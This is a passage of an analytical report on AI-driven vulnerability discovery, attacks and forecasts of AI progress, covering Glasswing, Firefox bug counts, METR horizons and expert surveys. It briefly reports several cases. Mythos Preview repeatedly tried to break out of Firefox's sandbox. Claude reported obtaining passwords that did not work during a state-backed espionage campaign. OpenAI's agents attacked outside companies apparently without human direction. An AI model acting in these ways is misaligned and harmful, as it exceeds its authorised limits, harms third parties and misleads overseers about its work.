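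The discovery rate improved by about 0.19 log-odds a month and the patching rate by 0.16. The first figure nearly matches the rate for Cybench in 2025, but this could easily be a coincidence. The final used different software from the semifinal, and the teams had another year to work on their systems. DARPA (2024) awarded each finalist $2 million after the semifinal. Three AI companies then gave each finalist $50,000 in credits for running their models, up from $5,000 in the semifinal. Language models accounted for only $82,000 of the $359,000 that the teams spent on computing in the final, so a good deal of the work ran on other software. The improvement therefore reflects whole systems and their budgets, not only the models.

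After the final, DARPA offered prizes for using the systems on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time the offer ended in March 2026. The rise in real flaws found, from 1 to 18 to 83, does not reliably show how fast the systems improved, because in the contest rounds the teams were mainly looking for planted flaws, while the 83 came from months of paid searching for real ones.

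Google announced the first real flaw found by its Big Sleep agent, in the database program SQLite, in November 2024, and a batch of 20 in August 2025. Here too, we can't tell how much the agent improved without knowing how much code it searched in each period and at what cost.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the organisations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity.

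Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and a public dashboard tracks what happened to the findings. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes how many had been reported and how many patched by 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the counts for 2 November. The last column shows the doubling time implied by each pair of counts.

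| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 7.5 months |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2 months |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 2.0 months |

None of these figures is a doubling time for AI capability, because a model that stopped improving in May could have produced the same table. The number of candidates depends on how much code Anthropic scans. The number of reports depends largely on how many candidates people can check, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step. The number of patches depends on the maintainers, many of them volunteers, and lags because fixes take time. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

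The quality of the findings is also in dispute. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the dashboard's 629 includes every flaw that maintainers have published a fix for, whether or not they replied to the report. Dividing either number by 37,966 is misleading, because Anthropic has reported only 13% of these candidate flaws to maintainers. Of the reported flaws, 12% have a published fix.

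VulnCheck's doubts about the share of genuine flaws are better supported. Anthropic puts this share at 94.2%, up from 90.6% in May for the more serious candidates. KIberblick notes that the figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms checked, about 17% of the total, and that duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix still count as valid. More than 3,000 reports went to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic's newer scanning service also sent reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of the 34 that the project had published, it had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet decided on nine. Curl is probably an unusually hard case because people had already examined its code very thoroughly, but a maintainer there could reasonably have a much lower opinion of the findings than 94.2% suggests.

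By October the totals were far larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from Glasswing between April and July, based on a survey of some partners. Of these and 5,500 more from open-source scans, over 33,000 were rated high or critical, roughly three times the total in May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that the project was growing from about 50 organisations to about 200. More organisations searching for longer would have raised the total even if the model had not changed.

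VulnCheck measures Glasswing's output in CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It found 442 that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026. That small share may understate the project's output because one CVE can cover many flaws. Mozilla, for example, put 316 Firefox bugs into three CVEs.

### Firefox before and after the 2026 models

Mozilla has published the clearest monthly series from a single company, a count of the security bugs it fixed in Firefox, from all sources and at all levels of severity. The developer Simon Willison lists the monthly values. In 2025 they averaged 21.5 and never exceeded 31. In 2026 they were 25 in January, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, which is more than the total for 2025.

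Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks the April figure down by source.

| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Other internal techniques | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview accounts for nearly three quarters. Without the bugs it found, Mozilla would still have fixed about 115, more than five times the monthly average for 2025. Other models might also have found some of the bugs credited to Mythos Preview, only a little later.

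Anthropic instead emphasises that the 271 bugs in Firefox 150 were over ten times as many as Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) puts that earlier total at 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. But Mozilla also changed how it searched. After February, it built its own system, which sent many copies of a model to look for bugs in different files at once and had them confirm each suspicion with a working test. Mozilla credits both the better models and its better methods, without saying how much each contributed.

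A simple calculation shows how hard they are to separate. Suppose a program has N flaws and a model has a chance p of finding each one in a single pass through the code. If the passes are independent, k of them will find

N × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

flaws on average. With 1,000 flaws and a 2% chance, one pass finds 20 and twenty passes find 332. A much better model, with a 33% chance, would find about as many in a single pass. The number of bugs is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the model improved or Mozilla searched twenty times as hard.

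Separating the effect of the new model from that of the new system would require running both models in the same system, on the same version of Firefox and with the same budget. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and Mozilla's counts alone aren't enough to tell whether he is right. They show that the new model and new system together were far more productive than anything Mozilla had used before.

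The count will probably fall at some point even if models keep improving, because the April figure includes a backlog that had built up over decades. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old. Once Mozilla has fixed the backlog, a better model will have fewer bugs left to find, so a falling count would not be evidence that AI progress had slowed.

It is also hard to tell from the number of bugs how many attacks they would allow. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high-severity, usually because of how the program crashed, and does not normally check whether an attacker could exploit them. Firefox has several layers of defence, so an attacker generally has to combine several bugs. Mozilla's logs show that Mythos Preview repeatedly tried to get out of the browser's protected area by a route that an earlier redesign had closed.

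### Reported attacks and financial losses

Most evidence of how attackers use AI comes from the companies whose models or software they used. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making the main decisions. The attackers got into a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work. In May 2026, Google reported a zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had made with AI.

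These two cases show that attackers have used AI for serious work, but one can't calculate a rate from them. Anthropic could see the campaign because it ran on Anthropic's own service, but nobody can monitor an open-weight model on an attacker's own computer in the same way. Companies also choose which cases to publish. The two cases are too different to measure on one scale, since one was a campaign against many organisations and the other involved a single exploit.

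VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. This count doesn't measure attackers' use of AI. Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them first, and if that works, few should be exploited.

The FBI has long published yearly figures for internet crime. Victims reported losses of $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021, $10.3 billion in 2022, $12.5 billion in 2023 and $16.6 billion in 2024. Losses rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November 2022, so the 33% rise in 2024 can't simply be attributed to AI.

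Much of this money has nothing to do with breaking into computers. Fake investments alone accounted for about $6.6 billion of the 2024 total. AI may well help fraudsters write messages or imitate voices, but that is a different ability from finding flaws in software. The totals also depend on how many victims file complaints and how much a few of them lose. Estimating AI's contribution would require knowing which crimes involved AI and how much the criminals would have stolen without it.

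### Results in cryptography

In 2026, AI models also found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for signatures that quantum computers can't forge. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had already examined the scheme for two years, and finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK was not yet in use, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

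On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. They withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

Both results are remarkable, but each is a single event on a different problem, and there is no count of the schemes on which models tried and failed. HAWK's two years of expert review are not a human baseline in AISI's sense of the term, because the reviewers did not find the attack and nobody knows how much longer they would have needed.

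## Forecasts checked against results

The best-documented forecast about AI and security comes from a survey run by the newsletter publisher AI Digest around the start of 2025. Participants predicted what the best AI scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of that year. On Cybench, the set of competition puzzles, they expected only a little over half of the improvement that followed.

### The AI Digest survey

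Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The group therefore expected unusually fast progress in AI, and AI Digest did not pick its members for their knowledge of security.

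| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Share of the gain expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 52% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 73% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 99% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 144% |

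The last column compares gains in log-odds, except for RE-Bench, whose score isn't a percentage. On Cybench the forecasters expected a gain of

0.49 − (−0.62) = 1.11

and the actual gain was

1.52 − (−0.62) = 2.14.

If the log-odds of the best model's Cybench score had risen steadily through 2025, the model would have reached the score forecast for the end of the year in early July. On the other four benchmarks, the same forecasters were nearly right on two, somewhat too low on one and too high on one, so a general tendency to underestimate AI progress can't explain their miss on Cybench.

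Some of these percentages depend on which reported result is used. The OSWorld result was 66.3% when Epoch AI first wrote about the survey, which would put the expected share at 85% instead of 73%. Anthropic's later Cybench figure for the same model, 79% on slightly fewer tasks, would raise the Cybench share to 57%. Neither change affects the ranking, in which Cybench is the worst underestimate of the five.

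Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On Cybench, 70% of the 130 ranges contained the actual score of 82%. Across all seven numerical questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the result, close to the 80% that well-calibrated forecasters would achieve. The share was lowest, at 58%, for the question about AI companies' revenue.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the inaccurate Cybench forecasts, based on the few dozen participants who gave reasons for theirs. Some argued that the benchmark was hard, without extrapolating the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well on hacking puzzles would attract scrutiny.

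A participant who thought models would reach 80% but no company would admit it might have forecast 62% while being right about the technology. Participants were forecasting published scores, so their answers don't distinguish this view from the view that the puzzles were too hard. Anthropic did publish its scores, and used them as evidence that its models could help defenders.

Staff of the AI Futures Project, who had published a scenario of very rapid AI progress, forecast Cybench results particularly well compared with other participants. But the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that each of the three who shared their results did worst on either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where they expected more progress than there was. Across the whole survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmark results no better than those who expected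 them later.

The survey's 2026 edition closed on 25 January, before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and the GPT-6 models. The answers to its year-end questions are not yet known.

### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas during 2025. OpenAI's framework at the time had four levels, from low to critical.

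| Area | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Happened | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Happened | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Happened | 0.12 |

The average squared error is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Three questions are too few to conclude much, especially since one company decided all three outcomes. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no outcome because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

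The biological forecast missed partly because of how OpenAI defined the high level. A model qualified if it either helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many participants argued that the models couldn't help develop truly novel threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But by Epoch AI's account, GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition.

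The risk level a company assigns to a model depends on the company's judgment as well as on test results. Participants therefore had to predict what the models could do, how OpenAI would test them and how cautiously it would interpret the results. The score does not show which of the three a participant got wrong.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Biologists and biosecurity specialists made a much larger error about a test in their own field. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters predicted when an AI model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected this only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 matched a top team in April 2025, within months of the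 survey.

The test has 322 questions about laboratory problems, such as an unexpected experimental result, and many include an image. Test-takers must select the correct statements from a list, with no partial credit. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. The o3 model scored about 44%. The forecast used a harder comparison than the average virologist, because team members can pool their knowledge and only the best of the five teams counted.

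The forecasters predicted when a model would outperform the best team, while the institute reports that o3 matched one. This difference could move the date slightly, but not by the five years or more that separate the result from most of the forecasts.

The size of the error is weak evidence of how well these experts judge the speed of progress. The test was new, so they had no long series of scores to extrapolate, and o3 came out only months after they answered. They could have been right about the rate of improvement and still missed by years because they misjudged how good the models already were. The institute describes the experts as underestimating "current" capabilities. On Cybench, by contrast, AI Digest gave participants the current score, so their error must have been about future progress.

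The institute asked about thirteen possible AI capabilities. It thinks AI has probably also achieved a second one, strong performance on long written questions about biological risks. The same forecasts could still turn out to be accurate, or even too early, for the other eleven, and people naturally cite the virology result.

### Test answers and laboratory success

The usual reply is that doing experiments, unlike answering questions about them, requires manual skill, equipment and the patience to repeat failed steps. Written troubleshooting questions also describe the problem clearly, whereas a novice in a laboratory may not notice that anything has gone wrong or know which details matter.

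A randomised trial published in February 2026 supports this reply. In mid-2025 the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of virology-related laboratory tasks, 77 with AI models and the internet and 76 with the internet alone. Four people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five without it. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

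The trial can't rule out that AI helps substantially, because so few people completed the sequence. RAND's trial of cyberattacks by novices had the same weakness, since almost nobody finished its harder chains. Both trials also used models from 2025. Still, anyone who took o3's test score to mean that novices with a chatbot would soon do expert laboratory work would have expected a much clearer difference.

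The forecasters can't use this trial to defend their prediction, though, because they had predicted the test score. The trial is relevant to how much risk they thought such a score would imply. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. A model has now done so, but the 1.5% is not necessarily the experts' current estimate.

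That reading is doubtful. Someone who thinks a score is impossible before 2030 will assume that any model that achieves it sooner must be extraordinary in other ways. When an ordinary commercial model achieves it, the same person may reasonably decide that the test was easier than it looked. The institute would have to ask the experts again to find out. The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, their median risk estimate was 1.25% without extra safeguards and 0.4% with both protection of models against misuse and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

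### The expert panel's time-horizon forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants predicted the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours, and when a model would reach eight hours.

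The two answers can be turned into doubling times. For the experts, growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is log2(3.4/1.5) = 1.18 doublings in the 8.4 months from the start of the survey to the end of the year, so

D = 8.4/1.18 ≈ 7.1 months.

The table does the same for the other groups, and for the growth between the end of 2026 and the eight-hour mark, assuming each group meant the end of the year it named.

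| Group | End of 2026 | Doubling time in 2026 | Eight hours reached | Doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 | 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 | 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 | 93 months |

The figures for 2026 are close to what METR's long-run doubling time of seven months would give. AISI had calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's more recent data, which would have given 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4.2) = 6 hours. The later figures imply that progress would then slow drastically. Perhaps no individual held both views, since each median comes from a separate question. But a group that expected even the slower seven-month trend to continue would have put the eight-hour mark around September 2027.

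On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and amounted to 89% of the doublings the experts had expected by December.

The forecasts were too low partly because of timing. The 1.5-hour figure in the question described an older model. Anthropic had introduced Mythos Preview in April, so participants could have known that a stronger model existed, but METR had not yet measured it. Anyone who took 1.5 hours as the state of the art and added a normal year's progress would have forecast too low.

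Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours is also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that METR's 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, with a plausible range from no change to 50% longer. A 20% correction would raise Mythos Preview's horizon to 3.7 hours, above the experts' year-end forecast of 3.4. But it would also raise the starting figure from 1.5 to 1.8 hours, leaving the number of doublings unchanged, so it is fairer to judge the forecast by growth than by whether a model crossed 3.4 hours. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) likewise found that various changes to METR's analysis moved doubling times by less than 10%, even though one of them, counting failed human attempts, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

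### What METR has measured since

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

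A work week is about 40 hours, and METR's headline figures are usually 50% horizons. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it was on METR's earlier software tasks, it would now be around eight hours. That is more than twice what the experts forecast for the end of 2026, and it equals the milestone they expected in 2030. The conversion is rough because METR has changed its tasks, which may have changed the ratio.

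Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a different conversion, based on Epoch AI's general index of model capabilities, and estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three, but both are well above 3.4 hours, so the panel's forecast was very probably too low for the kind of task METR uses.

Naam mainly argues that such tasks are a poor guide to real work. He calculates that the 26.7 hours is 133 times the 80% horizon in OpenAI's data on its own research, which would make that horizon about 12 minutes. METR's new open-ended tasks also support this view, since its staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful. A panellist who answered with everyday work in mind could therefore have had a fairly accurate picture of the world and still lost points.

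### An earlier wave, on programming

In an earlier wave, between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the same panel predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the median forecast for the end of 2030, shortly after the survey closed.

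A reader pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run has about a 5% chance of solving five or more in a set of 15, and about an 18% chance of doing so at least once in four sets.

GPT-5.2 is therefore probably better than the experts expected for 2026, but it's unclear by how much. The question was also about the highest score, which luck can only raise. People who forecast the record on a small, noisy test can easily forget that they should predict a higher score than they think the best model's real ability would earn.

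### Cotra's revisions

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, has revised her forecasts in public. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Her 20th and 80th percentile estimates were about 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Her forecast implied that the horizon would double about every five months, faster than the long-run trend.

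Seven weeks later, Cotra withdrew her 24-hour forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and 24 hours no longer seemed plausible to her after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to Opus 4.6 having solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours.

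The November result of about a work week is above her January forecast and near the top of its range. It is well below 100 hours, but the year isn't over. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of 12 hours in early February would grow to about 46 hours in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, and to about 96 hours by the end of December. The March revision could turn out to be about right.

Cotra also doubts whether the measure is still meaningful for tasks this long. A project that takes one person several months can usually be split into smaller pieces that different people could do in parallel. If models can do all the pieces and manage dividing up the work, the horizon measured in one person's time could suddenly become very long without a comparable jump in ability.

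In August she checked ten other predictions from January, two in each of five areas, on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). She had given five about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and the other five about 20%, so she should expect five to come true. By 13 August, AI had clearly fulfilled two, by playing a video game as well as a ten-year-old and by solving the hardest problem in the year's mathematical olympiad. A third, making a simple visual novel, had probably come true, and a fourth, writing a publishable mathematics paper, had come true "in spirit", but there was no sign of an AI-planned wedding.

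AI has reached three or four of an expected five milestones with more than four months left, which is ahead of schedule but not dramatically so. Cotra estimates that milestones are arriving 30 to 50% faster than she predicted. None of the tasks she chose is a security task, and she adds that she chose ones that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

Some forecasters have also revised their expectations toward slower progress. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen good arguments for much faster progress, which might have produced a 50% horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Horizons had been doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical rate, but had not made the large jump he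 had considered plausible. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

### Official and scientific assessments

Governments and scientific bodies usually state their forecasts in words, so anyone checking them must first decide what would count as a miss. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an assessment of how AI would affect the cyber threat up to 2027. It judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks unlikely before 2027 and expected that skilled attackers would still have to be involved.

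British intelligence assessments use a fixed scale on which "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25 to 35%. The statement is therefore close to a proper forecast, although people could disagree about what counts as "advanced".

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 fits the centre's forecast well, since people still made the main decisions. The July 2026 incident is harder to classify, because OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies apparently without any person directing them. If that counts, something the centre considered unlikely happened more than five months before the forecast period ended.

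There is a good case for not counting the July incident. The assessment was about what hostile groups would do with AI, and this was an accident inside a leading laboratory. A criminal group would have needed access to the same models with the same restrictions removed. AISI's Zero Energy results don't count either, because no real network was attacked, though they do show that a lack of suitable models no longer prevents such attacks. If the July incident does count, the penalty would be 0.49, the same as for the AI Digest participants' biological forecast, but a forecaster who gives events a 30% chance should expect three in ten of them to happen.

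The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 stated that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete attack in the real world. This described the evidence at the time, so an incident five months later doesn't make it false. Nor did it predict that such attacks were years away. The report's observations about agents failing partway through an attack became outdated much sooner, when Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April.

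### Forecasts of attacks and losses

Forecasts about harm are rarer than forecasts about test scores, and the few that exist don't suggest that forecasters underestimated the harm. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site, the crowd's final estimate was a 4% chance that a state would use AI in an attack that disrupted a G20 country's critical infrastructure by July 2026. No such attack happened. The strict conditions excluded blocked attacks, most disruptions under two hours, and data thefts that did not interrupt operations. The 2025 espionage campaign would not have qualified.

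The crowd's penalty was only 0.0016, but a forecaster who had said 15% would also have done well, with a penalty of 0.02. A single unlikely event that doesn't happen is weak evidence of skill. It does show that one can expect very capable models and still expect few spectacular attacks in the near future.

Nobody can yet check the expert panel's forecasts about cybercrime. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), participants predicted the losses that victims would report to the FBI if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and if it was rapid. The baseline was the nearly $21 billion in losses reported in 2025.

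| Median expert forecast | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 | Growth per year to 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion | 14% |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion | 22% |

Losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing about 27% a year. The experts' median forecast therefore assumes that growth will slow even if AI advances rapidly. As with the time horizons, the data do not yet show this slowdown. The experts may have had good reasons to expect one, because losses can't grow at 27% a year forever and banks and companies respond to fraud. But if the recent trend continued, losses would reach about $88 billion in 2031, close to the $93 billion that the experts gave them a one-in-four chance of exceeding in the rapid scenario.

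The 2026 figure will be the first that anyone can check, but it will be an imperfect test of the experts' views on hacking. Many of them expected AI to increase losses mainly through deception, such as imitated voices and personalised messages. A total of $31 billion could come entirely from fraud that involved no AI-written exploits.

### Why forecasts came out too low

The best-supported explanation is that forecasters failed to extrapolate. Participants' reasons for their Cybench forecasts support it, as does the panel's expectation that AI would not manage eight-hour tasks until 2030. But forecasters who do extrapolate still have to choose which period's trend to extend. The panel's forecast for 2026 matches the trend since 2019 almost exactly, and would have been much more accurate if it had followed the trend since 2024. Cotra had noticed this ambiguity in January and raised her forecast,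 but not by enough.

The choice is even harder in security, where AISI's own estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 within three months. A forecaster who reasoned carefully from the November estimate would still have looked badly wrong by spring.

Outdated baselines explain part of some forecasting errors. They clearly mattered in the panel's eighth wave but had a limited effect in the AI Digest survey. Many participants in that survey saw a starting score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, when OpenAI's newly announced o3 had already reached 71.7%, yet the median forecast was still too high. The survey also gave an outdated figure of $4.7 billion for the revenue of three AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, typical growth assumptions would have led to forecasts of at most $19 billion, still well below the actual $30.4 billion.

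The belief that companies would hide their progress could have affected only forecasts about published results. Epoch AI notes that this belief can't fully explain the miss on biological risk, because companies had the same incentive to hide progress in cybersecurity and autonomy, where the median forecast was on the right side of 50%. Nor could it have affected forecasts for the Virology Capabilities Test, which outsiders could run themselves.

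However, underestimates may simply be more visible than other forecasts. People write essays with titles like "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", but rarely about forecasts that were accurate. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 258 people predicted the best score on SWE-bench Verified by the end of April 2026. The community's estimate was 84.7% and the result was 83%. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were slightly too high, which attracted less notice than her revision of March 2026. The university competitors also expected too much of their AI assistant.

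Checking forecasts before their end date creates a further bias, separate from people's choice of what to write about, because the best score achieved so far can rise but never fall. A new model can show in May that a forecast for the end of the year was too low, but nobody can be sure that a forecast was too high until 31 December. Anyone who checks a set of forecasts halfway through will therefore find clear underestimates and no clear overestimates, even if the forecasters made equal numbers of both.

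Most of the evidence here comes from forecasts that were checked before they were due. The Mythos Preview result came in the third week of the panel's survey, the LiveCodeBench Pro result came a year before the forecast was due, and o3 matched the virologists years before the predicted date. Cotra's March essay is subtitled "Revisiting a prediction ten months early". Experts did underestimate AI in these cases, and some of the misses are too large to be chance. But these cases can't establish how often experts underestimate AI, because overestimates of the same size haven't had time to appear.

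The five benchmark forecasts in the AI Digest survey can be checked because they were for the end of 2025, which has passed. Only the forecast for Cybench, a security benchmark, was far too low. Security therefore looks like an exception among the abilities in the survey, but the evidence is one benchmark in one year. The survey's forecasts for 2026 will provide a second test once results are available.

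## What practitioners, officials and outside observers say about the pace

Security professionals and officials have answered surveys, tested models at work, talked to reporters and issued warnings, but most have never made a forecast that could be scored for accuracy. Governments and companies act on these statements, some of which draw on experience that no benchmark covers.

### A survey of national security professionals

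The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of them worked or had worked for the US government. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, supported the survey.

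Forty-two people answered the questions on cybersecurity. Of these, 57% expected AI to shift the near-term balance towards attackers, and 88% expected it to bring significant or transformational gains in defence. The two answers are compatible, because defenders can gain a great deal while attackers gain more or gain sooner. But the 57% is only 24 people. Even if the 42 had been a random sample of the profession, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, so the profession could be evenly divided.

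Most of the survey's questions are about what extraordinarily powerful AI would mean for war, policy and defence, and how worried respondents are. In their foreword, the institute's chief executive and a retired general write that every finding rests on the assumption that AI could become that powerful.

In the survey, 92% of respondents said today's AI agents could find software vulnerabilities on their own faster than experts, and 82% said agents could match experts on specific tasks. These answers agree with the test results from the same spring. But the survey can't show how quickly opinion is changing, because nobody asked the same people a year earlier. Respondents also gave 2032 as their median best guess for the arrival of human-level general AI, though that forecast isn't about security.

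AI was also improving while the survey was open. Over those two and a half months, the length of task that models can complete would grow about 1.4-fold at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. In the institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the lead author says that many respondents had revised their own predictions in the preceding months. Six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

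The results page for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 33% of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons development, and that 37% thought it would within two to three years. The press release matches the results page. Only 25 people answered the questions on biological and chemical weapons, so about eight of them thought the risk had already risen. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes different figures from Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who said at the launch event that 70% chose "already" and another 33% chose "within two to three years". Those can't both be right because they add up to 103%, and 70% is the sum of the two published figures.

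Hopkins was surprised by how much respondents agreed, because she hears more doubt from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Specialists and policymakers differed in a similar way over cybersecurity that spring.

### Attackers first, defenders later

The idea that attackers will benefit from AI sooner than defenders predates the models of 2026. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) divided attacks on computer systems into seven steps and graded the evidence that AI had affected each one. It did the same for the steps of defence. The four grades were no demonstrated effect, research papers only, some real-world use, and large-scale use.

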